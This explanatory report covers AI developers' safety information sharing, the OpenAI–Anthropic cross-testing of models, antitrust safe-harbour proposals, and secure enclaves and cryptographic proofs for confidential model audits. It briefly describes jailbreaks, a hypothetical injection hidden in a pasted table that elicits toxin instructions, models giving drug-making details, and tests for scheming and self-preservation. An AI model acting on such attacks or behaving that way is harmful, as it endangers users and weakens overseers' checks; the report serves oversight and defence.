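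The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For example, a member may use a shared jailbreak to test its own model, or to generate training data that closes a known safety gap. This limit is hard to enforce, since training data that closes a safety gap might also make the model more useful to customers.

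In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could be used for either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum said the exchange had helped members make their models safer.

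Outsiders can't check much of this. The progress update omits how many reports members exchanged, how many flaws they fixed and how quickly. The agreement isn't public, so it's unclear whether members must share anything, or what happens if they misuse what they receive. The Forum's publications on the agreement don't mention removing the sender's name.

There are good reasons to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret. But a statement that members had exchanged 40 jailbreaks and fixed 35 of them would barely help attackers, and it would show whether the exchange was busy or nearly idle. The level of activity matters because members have an incentive to withhold their findings.

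The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. As of mid-2026, SpaceXAI and smaller companies were still not members, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Each new recipient makes it more likely that a jailbreak will leak, but an attacker who finds some models patched can move to one whose developer never got the warning.

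The Forum also wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reports to governments. If describing a near miss to other members triggered a duty to report it, firms would describe fewer near misses. This argument is convenient for an industry body. It's probably right about minor incidents, but it's a poor reason to keep a serious incident from a regulator.

### Sharing signs of distillation

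In April 2026, several accounts described Forum members working together against distillation (copying a model by training on its answers). The original report was Bloomberg's, which Bloomberg Law published as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Citing people familiar with the matter, it said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service.

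Rival developers have a reason to share information, because each may see too little of an attack to act on it. Suppose someone trying to copy their models sends 90,000 suspicious requests, spread evenly over three developers, and each developer investigates only above 50,000. Each sees 30,000 and does nothing, although together they would have noticed. Just Security lists information that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, considers useful to share, including account details, network origins and hashed prompts. A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a text. Two firms can compare hashes to check whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other, but changing a single word changes the hash.

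The exchange may have been quite limited. In June, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, asked Congress for clear guidance on what firms may share under competition law, and said it would be especially valuable on distillation (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Just Security also quotes Meserole's testimony that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. This is consistent with the Bloomberg report if members were exchanging signs of distillation but not planning a joint response.

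Distillation should be one of the easier subjects for rivals to cooperate on, because each loses money when someone copies its model. If lawyers slowed the exchange even on this subject, they may well slow exchanges more on subjects where the benefits go mostly to the public.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged information directly. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, all of which were already on sale, and both published their results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. According to OpenAI (2025), both firms relaxed some of the models' external safeguards.

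| Tests | Main findings |
|---|---|
| OpenAI on Claude: keeping hidden instructions secret | Claude did as well as OpenAI's best reasoning models, or slightly better |
| OpenAI on Claude: jailbreaks | Claude resisted less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI on Claude: invented facts | Claude declined to answer as many as 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini declined less often but invented more |
| OpenAI on Claude: scheming (covertly working against instructions or oversight) | Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates |
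| Anthropic on OpenAI's models: misuse | o3 was the most robust; GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more often |

The last row comes from Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), which also reports that the more cooperative models sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Neither firm found a model that seemed seriously misaligned. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic also looked for flattery, self-preservation and abilities that could undermine safety tests.

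The comparisons aren't entirely fair. OpenAI's testers had developed some of the prompts by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, then reused them on Claude. Claude may have done well on those prompts partly because nobody had tailored them to it. OpenAI also found that its automatic grader had made mistakes. After OpenAI accounted for them, Claude performed about as well as o3 in one jailbreak scenario.

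Neither firm describes handing over weights or unreleased models, but both exposed more than they would in an ordinary sale. OpenAI saw how Claude behaved with fewer safeguards and published excerpts of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic could in principle have read OpenAI's prompts as they arrived. Those prompts showed where OpenAI had looked for weaknesses in its own models, which an outside auditor's prompts wouldn't have revealed.

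The exercise took fairly little effort, since OpenAI found the tests "straightforward to run". OpenAI says the results mostly confirmed its existing research priorities, though it valued some of Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, such as tests of whistleblowing. Customers may find the published comparison more useful, because each firm had a commercial reason to look hard for the other's faults. But each also had a reason to soften its criticism, because the other was about to publish a report on it.

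OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and suggested that common testing tools would make future rounds easier. The two firms have kept working together in other ways. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

### Why competition law makes firms cautious

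Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, whatever the firms' reasons. Courts judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Because the law targets agreements, a developer that decides alone to publish the decimal-point flaw runs little risk of breaking it.

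Exchanging information can raise prices even when the firms don't agree on a price. Suppose a developer charges hospitals $10 for a batch of queries and plans to cut the price to $8 in January, when it expects a rival to launch. If it learns that the rival has postponed the launch until June, it can keep charging $10 for another five months, 25% more than hospitals would otherwise have paid.

A joint pause, in which developers agree to stop training a certain kind of model until they have better safeguards, is legally riskier still. Felstead thinks it could be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily see an agreement to delay products as a restriction of output, a classic offence under the Sherman Act.

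A neutral body can reduce these risks by passing on what members need for safety and leaving out information that would help them limit competition among themselves. The table gives a rough guide.

| Information | Value for safety | Danger to competition | What the body could pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working jailbreak | High | Low | The attack and an outline of the fix |
| Test results for an unreleased model | Moderate | Moderate, because they show what is coming | A warning about the danger, without scores |
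| Release date | Low, except for timing a fix | High | One deadline for all members |
| Planned computing capacity | Low | High, because it indicates future output | Nothing |
| Prices and costs | None | Very high | Nothing |

A neutral body can also keep records of what it passes on and leave each member to decide on its own how to respond. But firms can't make a price agreement legal by arranging it through a third party, and the sharing arrangement is itself an agreement between rivals.

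Courts would probably uphold most safety exchanges, but a company lawyer has to approve them first. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. Firms can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but this is too slow when a researcher has just found a dangerous jailbreak, because reviews often take months, according to Just Security.

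### Proposed safe harbours

A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects firms from liability if they meet certain conditions. The quickest option is for the two agencies to issue new guidance. They did this for cybersecurity in April 2014, when they announced that competition law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. However, guidance doesn't stop private parties from suing, and it doesn't affect state law.

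Congress could instead extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The law guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The law excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers.

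The closest precedent is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts firms from competition law when they share cyber threat information for cybersecurity purposes. The chair of a House subcommittee cited it as current authority in June 2026, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers some research sharing between AI developers, but Just Security says it doesn't cover current AI risks. Reports of hackers trying to steal model weights look like ordinary cyber threat information, unlike findings that a model deceives its testers.

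In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would create a similar exemption for AI. The bill covers six kinds of risk, including theft or distillation by countries such as China, help with weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over AI. Firms could share information about these risks in good faith, provided that at most an "insubstantial part" of what they did had another purpose. If sued, they would have to prove this themselves. Recipients would need internal controls to limit other uses of the information.

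The bill would also let firms agree to delay or limit a model's development or release, if they first told the Justice Department about the risk and the planned restriction. The department could still ask a court to stop them if their actions were likely to increase the covered risks overall. The bill explicitly excludes price fixing, market division, boycotts and exchanges of price and cost information from the sharing exemption. It doesn't repeat this list for joint delays, where it arguably matters most, although a delay would still need to have safety as its exclusive purpose.

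The decimal-point flaw would probably not qualify. It could harm many patients, but it isn't a weapon, a theft or a loss of control over a hospital's systems. Developers would have to rely on ordinary competition law to share it.

In mid-September, Claims Journal carried a report that senators had added the bill to the annual defence bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. By mid-October, the House and a Senate committee had passed different versions of the defence bill, so Congress had not settled on a final text. Cooper and Burke (2026) compare the two versions in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

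### The case against an exemption

One objection to an antitrust waiver is that firms don't need one. OpenAI's policy chief said in September that the company saw no need for a waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A Just Security article by supporters of the bill who gave input on it concedes that the 2015 law may not have changed much about what was legal, but argues that its main benefit was certainty.

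Others suspect the firms' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development. Ferguson is open to some guidance on collaboration, having voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading firms from competition.

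This worry is reasonable for joint delays. If three leading developers agreed to wait six months, each would spend less on competing, and customers would wait longer for better models. Smaller firms might also feel pressure to follow a timetable they had no part in setting. The Justice Department would know about the plan in advance but would rely heavily on the firms' own account of the danger.

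The worry is much weaker when developers share a jailbreak. Two developers fixing the same flaw seems unlikely to make hospitals pay more. Congress could therefore exempt information sharing first and debate joint delays separately. One of the bill's supporters, in a statement published by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026), argues that once sharing is legally safe, companies "lose the excuse for staying silent". If they still shared little, that would suggest competition law had not been the main obstacle.

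### A flaw found just before a rival's launch

Suppose developer A discovers that instructions hidden in a pasted table can make its model explain how to produce a dangerous toxin. The same trick works on a model that rival B plans to launch in ten days. Both developers belong to a neutral body with rules like the Forum's.

Developer A patches its own model and sends the neutral body the attack with an outline of the fix. The body removes A's name and sends the report to every member at once. Sending it only to developer B would suggest that the body knew something about B's model, and would leave the other members exposed. B tries the attack, finds that it works, and has to choose between patching quickly, delaying the launch and launching anyway.

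B should make that choice alone. If B offers to postpone its launch in exchange for A postponing its next one, they are negotiating over output, and under the proposed bill they would have to notify the Justice Department first. The body shouldn't tell A what B decided, though A may be able to guess if B's launch is delayed by two weeks shortly after the report goes out.

A could also withhold its report until B has launched, so that B has to deal with an embarrassing failure in public, or exaggerate a minor flaw to make B hesitate. The body could require members to report a flaw within, say, five days of confirming it, and could reproduce each attack before passing it on. Reproducing attacks is fairly easy, but the deadline is hard to enforce without access to A's internal records, which only an auditor or regulator is likely to have.

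If B launches without a fix, the body can do little more than remind B of the danger or expel it, and if expelled, B won't receive the next warning. The body may also be unable to warn the hospital-software firm, because the report is confidential and the firm isn't a member.

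## How secure enclaves keep both the model and the test secret

Auditors and neutral bodies have to see the secrets they handle, so the firms have to trust them not to misuse those secrets. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, reduces the need for this trust. The auditor can load its 1,000 prompts, and the developer its weights, onto a computer whose contents neither side can read. The cloud company that owns the computer can't read them either. Both sides still have to trust the firm that made the chip.

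### What the chip does

An enclave depends on a secret in the hardware. According to Trask and colleagues, the manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a *private key* from them, which it uses to sign statements. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching *public key*, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leaked, an attacker could forge the chip's signatures.

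A separate key protects the data. The chip creates it when an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. A technician at the cloud company who copied the memory would get only scrambled data. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything that goes to disk.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor, so the weights and prompts have to travel between the two. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes GPUs with their own enclave features, such as Nvidia's H100, from ordinary GPUs attached to an enclave on the main processor. With an ordinary GPU, the data crosses the connection unencrypted, which makes some attacks possible. A model that needs several GPUs has more connections to protect. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues note in *Hardware-Enabled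 Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that the H100 has special hardware for encrypting its traffic with the main processor, but that the links between GPUs would probably need such hardware too.

### Checking what software is running

Encrypted memory doesn't keep the prompts secret if the program inside the enclave sends them to the developer, so the auditor needs to know exactly what software is running. The auditor checks this using *measurements*, which are hashes of the software, the same kind of fingerprint that rival firms can use to compare prompts. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that will run the test. A change to any layer changes its hash, so the auditor can detect it.

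The chip signs the measurements to produce an *attestation*. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares each measurement with the value it expects. The auditor sends nothing unless they all match.

A dishonest cloud operator could save a good attestation, load different software, and then send the auditor the old attestation. To prevent this, the auditor sends the enclave a *nonce*, a random number used only once, and accepts an attestation only if the chip signed it together with that number. The operator could also forward a fresh attestation from a real enclave while sending the prompts to another machine. So the enclave creates a new pair of keys when it starts and puts the public one in the attestation. If the auditor encrypts the prompts with that key, only the enclave that produced the attestation can decrypt them.

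A hash doesn't show what a program does. Programmers write readable source code, which other software turns into the file that runs. Building the same source code twice often gives slightly different files, for example because each contains the time of the build. A *reproducible build* removes these differences, so anyone who builds the public source code gets the same file and the same hash. The auditor can read and build the source code itself, or leave this to someone it trusts. According to Trask and colleagues, a single honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

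The lowest layers of software are closed source, so users have to trust the chip maker for those, as they already do for the signature. Every user of the chip gets the same low-level firmware, so a cloud operator can't install a special version to spy on one customer. Users can also reject a chip whose firmware is out of date, because the operator can't misreport the version.

### Why two customers need more

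Chip makers designed enclaves to protect customers from the company that rents out the computer. Customers have little reason to fear the software, since they choose it themselves. When two customers share an enclave, the one that chooses the software could use it against the other.

A developer that sets up the enclave could add a line of code that copies every prompt to a file outside it. Even if the chip is genuine, the memory encryption works, and the attestation accurately identifies the program, the developer could read the auditor's prompts unless the auditor had read the source code and noticed the line before sending them.

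Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that no single party should control how the enclave program is built. If the model's owner builds it, the data's owner can't be sure that it doesn't copy the data, and the model's owner would have the same worry about a program built by the cloud company. All of them should be able to inspect the source code and confirm, for example through reproducible builds, that the finished program matches it. Otherwise, they can analyse the finished program with special tools or use a third party's program that others have already checked.

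Trask and colleagues illustrate the solution with the *millionaires' problem*, a classic cryptography puzzle. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two numbers, outputs the name of the richer person, deletes the numbers and shuts down. Both millionaires read the program and check the attestation before they send their balances. They don't need to trust each other, because the program can only output a name.

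### When the code is secret too

A model test is harder because some of the code is itself a trade secret. The code that runs the model can reveal its architecture, and the auditor's scoring code can reveal what the test checks for, so each side would have to approve the other's code without reading it.

Trask and colleagues get around this with a list of approved operations. Even a secret program consists of elementary operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, that anyone can find in open-source AI libraries. Only their arrangement is secret. The developer can black out parts of its code, provided those parts use only operations on the list. No listed operation can open a network connection or write data where it could leave the enclave. Software in the enclave checks that the blacked-out code uses only listed operations, and the auditor reads the rest.

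For example, the hidden code might multiply the numbers that represent a prompt by a table of weights in each of 60 layers. The auditor can't see how many layers there are, but it can be fairly confident that none of them sends the prompt anywhere. The auditor can black out parts of its scoring code under similar conditions.

The list doesn't restrict the result, which is supposed to leave the enclave. If the auditor's hidden code could put anything in the result, it could copy out some of the weights. A fixed format limits how much the code could copy. For example, a whole number from 0 to 1,000 can carry only about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

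The developer also has to write its code using only approved operations, which can be a lot of work. In a trial with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, replacing Google's proprietary operations would have taken too much engineering, and the auditor agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all the code.

### The prompts and the weights, step by step

In the hospital case, the protocol that Trask and colleagues describe would work like this:

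1. The two sides agree to run the test. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs them, and the auditor gathers its 1,000 prompts and scoring code. The developer could bring a more careful model than the one it sells. Nothing in the enclave prevents this, but the enclave can record a hash of the weights for later comparison with the model in use.

2. One side rents the enclave from a cloud company and starts it. That side could load altered software, but the measurements would then be wrong. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off. A developer might do this to avoid a test it expected to fail, which is a decent reason to let the auditor rent the enclave.

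3. Each side requests an attestation with its own nonce and checks the measurements. The cloud company could present an old attestation or one from another machine, but the nonce and the enclave's public key guard against this. Neither side has to rely on the other's check.

4. Each side can upload a mock version of its model or test, so that the other can write code that fits. The developer's mock might return random text in the right format, and the auditor's might contain ten invented questions. An auditor that made its mock questions too realistic could give away what the test covers, and no hardware would prevent that.

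5. Each side encrypts its real material for the enclave and uploads it. The cloud company carries the data but can't read it. The developer may prefer to store its encrypted weights in the cloud and have a key service release the decryption key only to an enclave with the right attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if this service belongs to the cloud company, an attacker who takes over the developer's cloud account could simply change the rule.

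6. Each side reviews the other's code. The developer could have included a line that saves the prompts, or the auditor could have asked for some of the weights as part of the result. A careful reader should catch this in visible code, and the approved list limits what hidden code can do. The enclave runs the code only after both sides approve it.

7. The enclave runs all 1,000 prompts and releases what the two sides agreed, such as "40 wrong doses", to one or both of them. It then shuts down. If a pharmacist has to mark the answers, the agreed result can be the answers themselves, encrypted so that only the auditor can read them.

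Trask and colleagues say that breaking these protections would take collusion between the cloud company and the chip maker. This assumes the approved code has no serious bugs and the hardware withstands attack, though researchers have sometimes attacked such hardware successfully. The need for collusion is also a weaker safeguard when the developer owns the cloud, as Google did in the Gemini trial. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation, so the auditor had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require.

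### Linking the score to the model a hospital uses

The hospital-software firm needs to know about the model that will answer its users, which may not be the model that was tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol that links the tested model to the one that answers users.

The audit runs much as above. At the end, the enclave hashes the weights and the test and signs a statement that links both hashes to the score. It publishes the statement in a *transparency log*, which is a public record. For example, the statement might link a weights hash beginning with 7f3a and a test hash beginning with c209 to a score of 960 correct answers on 1,000 prompts. Readers can't recover the weights or the prompts from the hashes, but the statement prevents the developer from attaching the score to a different model and the auditor from later claiming to have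 used a different test.

The developer then serves the model from a new enclave. This enclave downloads the audit statement from the log and includes it in its own attestation, which the hospital-software firm checks. When the developer loads a model, the enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the one in the audit statement. The firm sends its questions encrypted, and each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the model, the question and the audit score. If the model gives a wrong dose, the firm can prove to a regulator that the audited model gave it. The protocol also catches accidental errors, such as deploying the wrong version.

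This would let a deployer tell when a model has changed, which is often impossible from written documentation. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so even after a harmless update, the old score can no longer be matched to the model and the auditor has to repeat the test. The auditor can use the same prompts again because the test stays secret.

Some models are too large for the enclave that runs the test. For these, an enclave can make a *quantised* copy, which stores each weight less precisely, and sign a statement that the copy came from the original. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the developer could then use the copy's score to sell the original. This is risky if the two behave differently. In their prototype, a small Llama model with 4 bits per weight answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on a general knowledge test. The 16-bit version, which ran with somewhat different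 settings, scored 58.9%. A hospital should therefore find out which version was tested.

Even if the hashes match exactly, the model might still get doses wrong when it runs with the hospital-software firm's own system prompt and drug tables. The firm also can't read the test prompts to see whether they make a good test. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor agrees on the test with a regulator, so the firm would have to rely on the regulator's judgement.

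The developer could also test many versions and advertise only the best score. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that tried 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. The log would expose this only if it included every test and readers could tell which models were variants of each other.

Schnabl and colleagues point out that the same audit can run on hardware from several makers, so people can rely on whichever maker they trust. This makes the score more believable but the secrets less safe, because breaking any one enclave would be enough to leak the weights or the prompts.

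The protocol requires the developer to serve its model from enclaves, which isn't yet realistic for every model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May 2026 workshop on verifying AI, says enclaves were typically unsuitable for serving the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. But it describes the general goal of proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable and commercially useful. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights.

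### Methods that don't rely on a chip maker

Several cryptographic methods rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. People often mention them alongside enclaves, but they don't all protect the same things.

| Method | Hides the weights from the auditor | Hides the prompts from the developer | Shows which model ran | Whom or what to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Yes | Yes | Yes | The chip maker and the approved code |
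| Secure multiparty computation | Yes, but usually not the architecture | Yes | Not by itself | The other side to follow the protocol |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Yes | Not by itself | The mathematics, and the developer to use the right model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | No | Yes | The mathematics, and the developer not to misuse the prompts |

With *secure multiparty computation*, each side splits its secret numbers into random-looking pieces. Suppose the developer has a weight of 7 and the auditor's prompt contains a 3. The developer splits 7 into 52 and −45, keeps the 52 and sends the auditor the −45. The auditor splits 3 into 20 and −17, sends the developer the 20 and keeps the −17. The developer adds its two pieces and gets 72, while the auditor gets −62. These add up to 10, the sum of 7 and 3. In a real computation, the two sides combine their pieces only at the end, so they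 learn the final result and nothing in between. Multiplying, unlike adding, requires the two sides to exchange messages, and language models do a huge amount of multiplication.

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compared multiparty computation with an enclave for running secret benchmarks. With Llama-2-7B, each sample took 0.05 seconds in an enclave and 12.3 seconds with multiparty computation, about 230 times as long. Multiparty computation also required the two computers to exchange about 39 gigabytes per sample. At that rate, the auditor's 1,000 prompts would take nearly three and a half hours and 39 terabytes of traffic. Long answers would take more time and traffic, because the model has to run again for each new word.

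The method has become somewhat faster since. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports that BERT-large, a much smaller language model, can process 128 tokens in 3.0 seconds, compared with 4.0 seconds using Sigma, the system that Rajore and colleagues used. These times exclude generating the necessary cryptographic keys beforehand. The most efficient systems also assume that both sides follow the agreed protocol, which is a strong assumption when the auditor doesn't trust the developer.

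*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. In a toy version, the auditor would encrypt numbers by multiplying them by a secret key of 7, so 3 would become 21 and 5 would become 35. The developer could add these to get 56 without knowing the key, and the auditor would divide by 7 to get 8. (Real schemes are far harder to break.) In the same way, the auditor could send encrypted prompts and receive encrypted answers, while the weights stayed with the developer. But the auditor would have to trust the developer about which model produced the answers.

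In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered homomorphic encryption too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers have applied homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation to language models, but that both methods add significant overhead. By comparison, an enclave on a single H100 typically slows a model by a few percent, although the slowdown was about 15% in the worse of two cases that *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites.

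### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer publishes a *commitment* to its weights, which works much like a hash, and later proves that a particular answer came from those weights. The hospital-software firm can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. But the developer has to run the model on the actual prompt, so it can read the prompt. Zero-knowledge proofs could therefore replace the enclave that serves the hospital, but not the one that protects the auditor's test.

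These proofs have become much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in 2026, works on a Llama 4 model with 400 billion parameters and hides the weights. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, it handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100, or about nine seconds for a passage of 1,024 tokens. By default, each proof checks only the token that follows the passage. According to Song, a proof takes 71 to 93 times as much computing as reading the same passage normally.

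Solberg's system, Sable, proves an entire reply. For a 32-billion-parameter model, proving 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6 cents. Across the tests, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, so Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights completely. For now, Sable is mainly useful for models whose weights are already public.

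FlashProve and Sable both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and their proofs are about that version. They do this because ordinary AI software rounds numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which it adds them, which makes exact proofs difficult. In one of Solberg's tests, the whole-number version's first choice of next token matched the original's 86% of the time. A hospital could learn little about the original's doses from a proof about the whole-number version, so the auditor would have to test that version and the developer would have to sell it.

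Song avoids this problem by checking random parts of the original computation and allowing for small rounding differences, but this gives a weaker guarantee. At the default settings, a developer could skip just under half of the computation for every reply and still pass. The checks should catch a developer that swaps in a cheaper model, because nearly every part of the computation would then be wrong, but they could miss smaller changes. Song also hasn't finished proving that the newest version keeps the weights secret.

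*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also uses spot checks, on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Song reports that the method proved 5 of the largest model's 163 blocks in about 21 minutes, but it doesn't hide the weights.

A developer could combine the methods by running the auditor's secret test in an enclave and using proofs for everyday replies. Proving every reply would take a lot of computation. In Song's test with a very small model, a proof took about 100 times as long as the reply. Song therefore suggests proving a random 1% of replies, which would roughly double the total computation. The developer would have to commit to every reply before learning which ones it must prove. Otherwise it could use the audited model for those replies and a cheaper one for the rest.

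## What enclave trials showed, cost and left exposed

Between 2024 and 2026, four groups tried using enclaves to test AI models. Three of the trials mainly tested the technology. In the fourth, both sides supplied things they wanted to keep secret.

| Who and when | Model | Test | Hardware | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, the UK's AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 | Five rows of a biology dataset | Nvidia H100 GPU | 28 minutes, of which about one was transfer and computing |
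| University of Cambridge, 2025 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Processors without a GPU | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an ordinary GPU |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | Reading the model's internals as it ran | Eight Nvidia H200 GPUs | The enclave added about 33% to the running time |
| Google DeepMind, AVERI, MLCommons, Singapore's AISI and OpenMined, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Unreleased prompts | One Nvidia H100 GPU | The test ran, but the report gives no scores |

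### A rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined is a non-profit that develops software for working on data without seeing it. Its 2024 trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of public data in place of AISI's secret tests. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. The participants spent the rest writing and approving the code.

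The participants had nothing to lose if the trial went wrong, so 28 minutes is probably a very low estimate for a real test. The researcher proposing the test could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Some participants found the security details overwhelming and asked for something simpler, like the lock icon that shows a web connection is secure.

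### What the computing costs

In the Cambridge trial, Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype of their protocol for linking an audit score to a model. They used Amazon enclaves, which had no access to a GPU. The model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and each token cost about 48 times as much.

Most of that difference came from running without a GPU. Running the same model on similar processors without an enclave cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens, about 22 times the GPU price. The enclave roughly doubled that cost, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine.

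The test was still cheap in absolute terms. If each of the hospital auditor's 1,000 prompts produced a 200-token answer, the answers would cost about $11.60 in this enclave and 24 cents on the GPU. Time is the larger problem, since the enclave would need about 30 hours and the GPU about 17 minutes. Testing a model a hundred times larger might take four months in the enclave, if the model fitted at all.

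GPUs with their own enclave features have mostly solved the overhead problem for smaller models. Schnabl and colleagues expected such GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a system that runs a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on an H100 enclave. Its software for attestation and encrypted requests adds less than 10% to the GPU's processing time, not counting any overhead from the enclave hardware itself.

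Running a model in an enclave slows it more when a tool is reading its internals. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested this with a tool from the UK's AISI that copies out a model's activations as it runs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the enclave made GLM-5.1 33.4% slower with this tool and 6.7% slower in normal use. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves, so they have some interest in showing that the overhead is manageable.

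The tool is slow in an enclave because it makes the main processor send each operation to the GPU separately. Producing one token takes hundreds of operations. The software normally records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token, but a replay skips the tool's own code, so the tool turns replays off. In an enclave, the traffic between the processor and the GPU is encrypted, which adds a small delay to each instruction. If a token takes 300 operations, the system incurs that delay 300 times instead of once.

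McCann-Sayles and Verma checked this explanation by turning replays off without loading the tool. In measurements that seem to come from a different model, the enclave then added 33.1%, compared with 38.3% with the tool loaded, so the tool's own code accounts for only a few percentage points. They suggested turning off replays only for the layers the auditor wants to read, but nobody had built this yet.

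These percentages compare the same slow mode with and without an enclave, so they understate how much reading a model's internals slows a job. In the same measurements, a job that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the tool and no enclave, and 2.168 seconds with both. The tool caused about two thirds of the total slowdown, and an auditor would face that part even if the developer handed over the weights.

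There is less evidence on the largest models. Tinfoil (2026) found hardly any earlier measurements that covered more than one GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) covers eight newer GPUs in a single machine, but doesn't measure transfers between machines, which it predicts will be harder to handle. A model with several terabytes of weights may well need more than one machine. The 2024 team also warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster could reveal something about the model.

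### Gemini and the unreleased prompts

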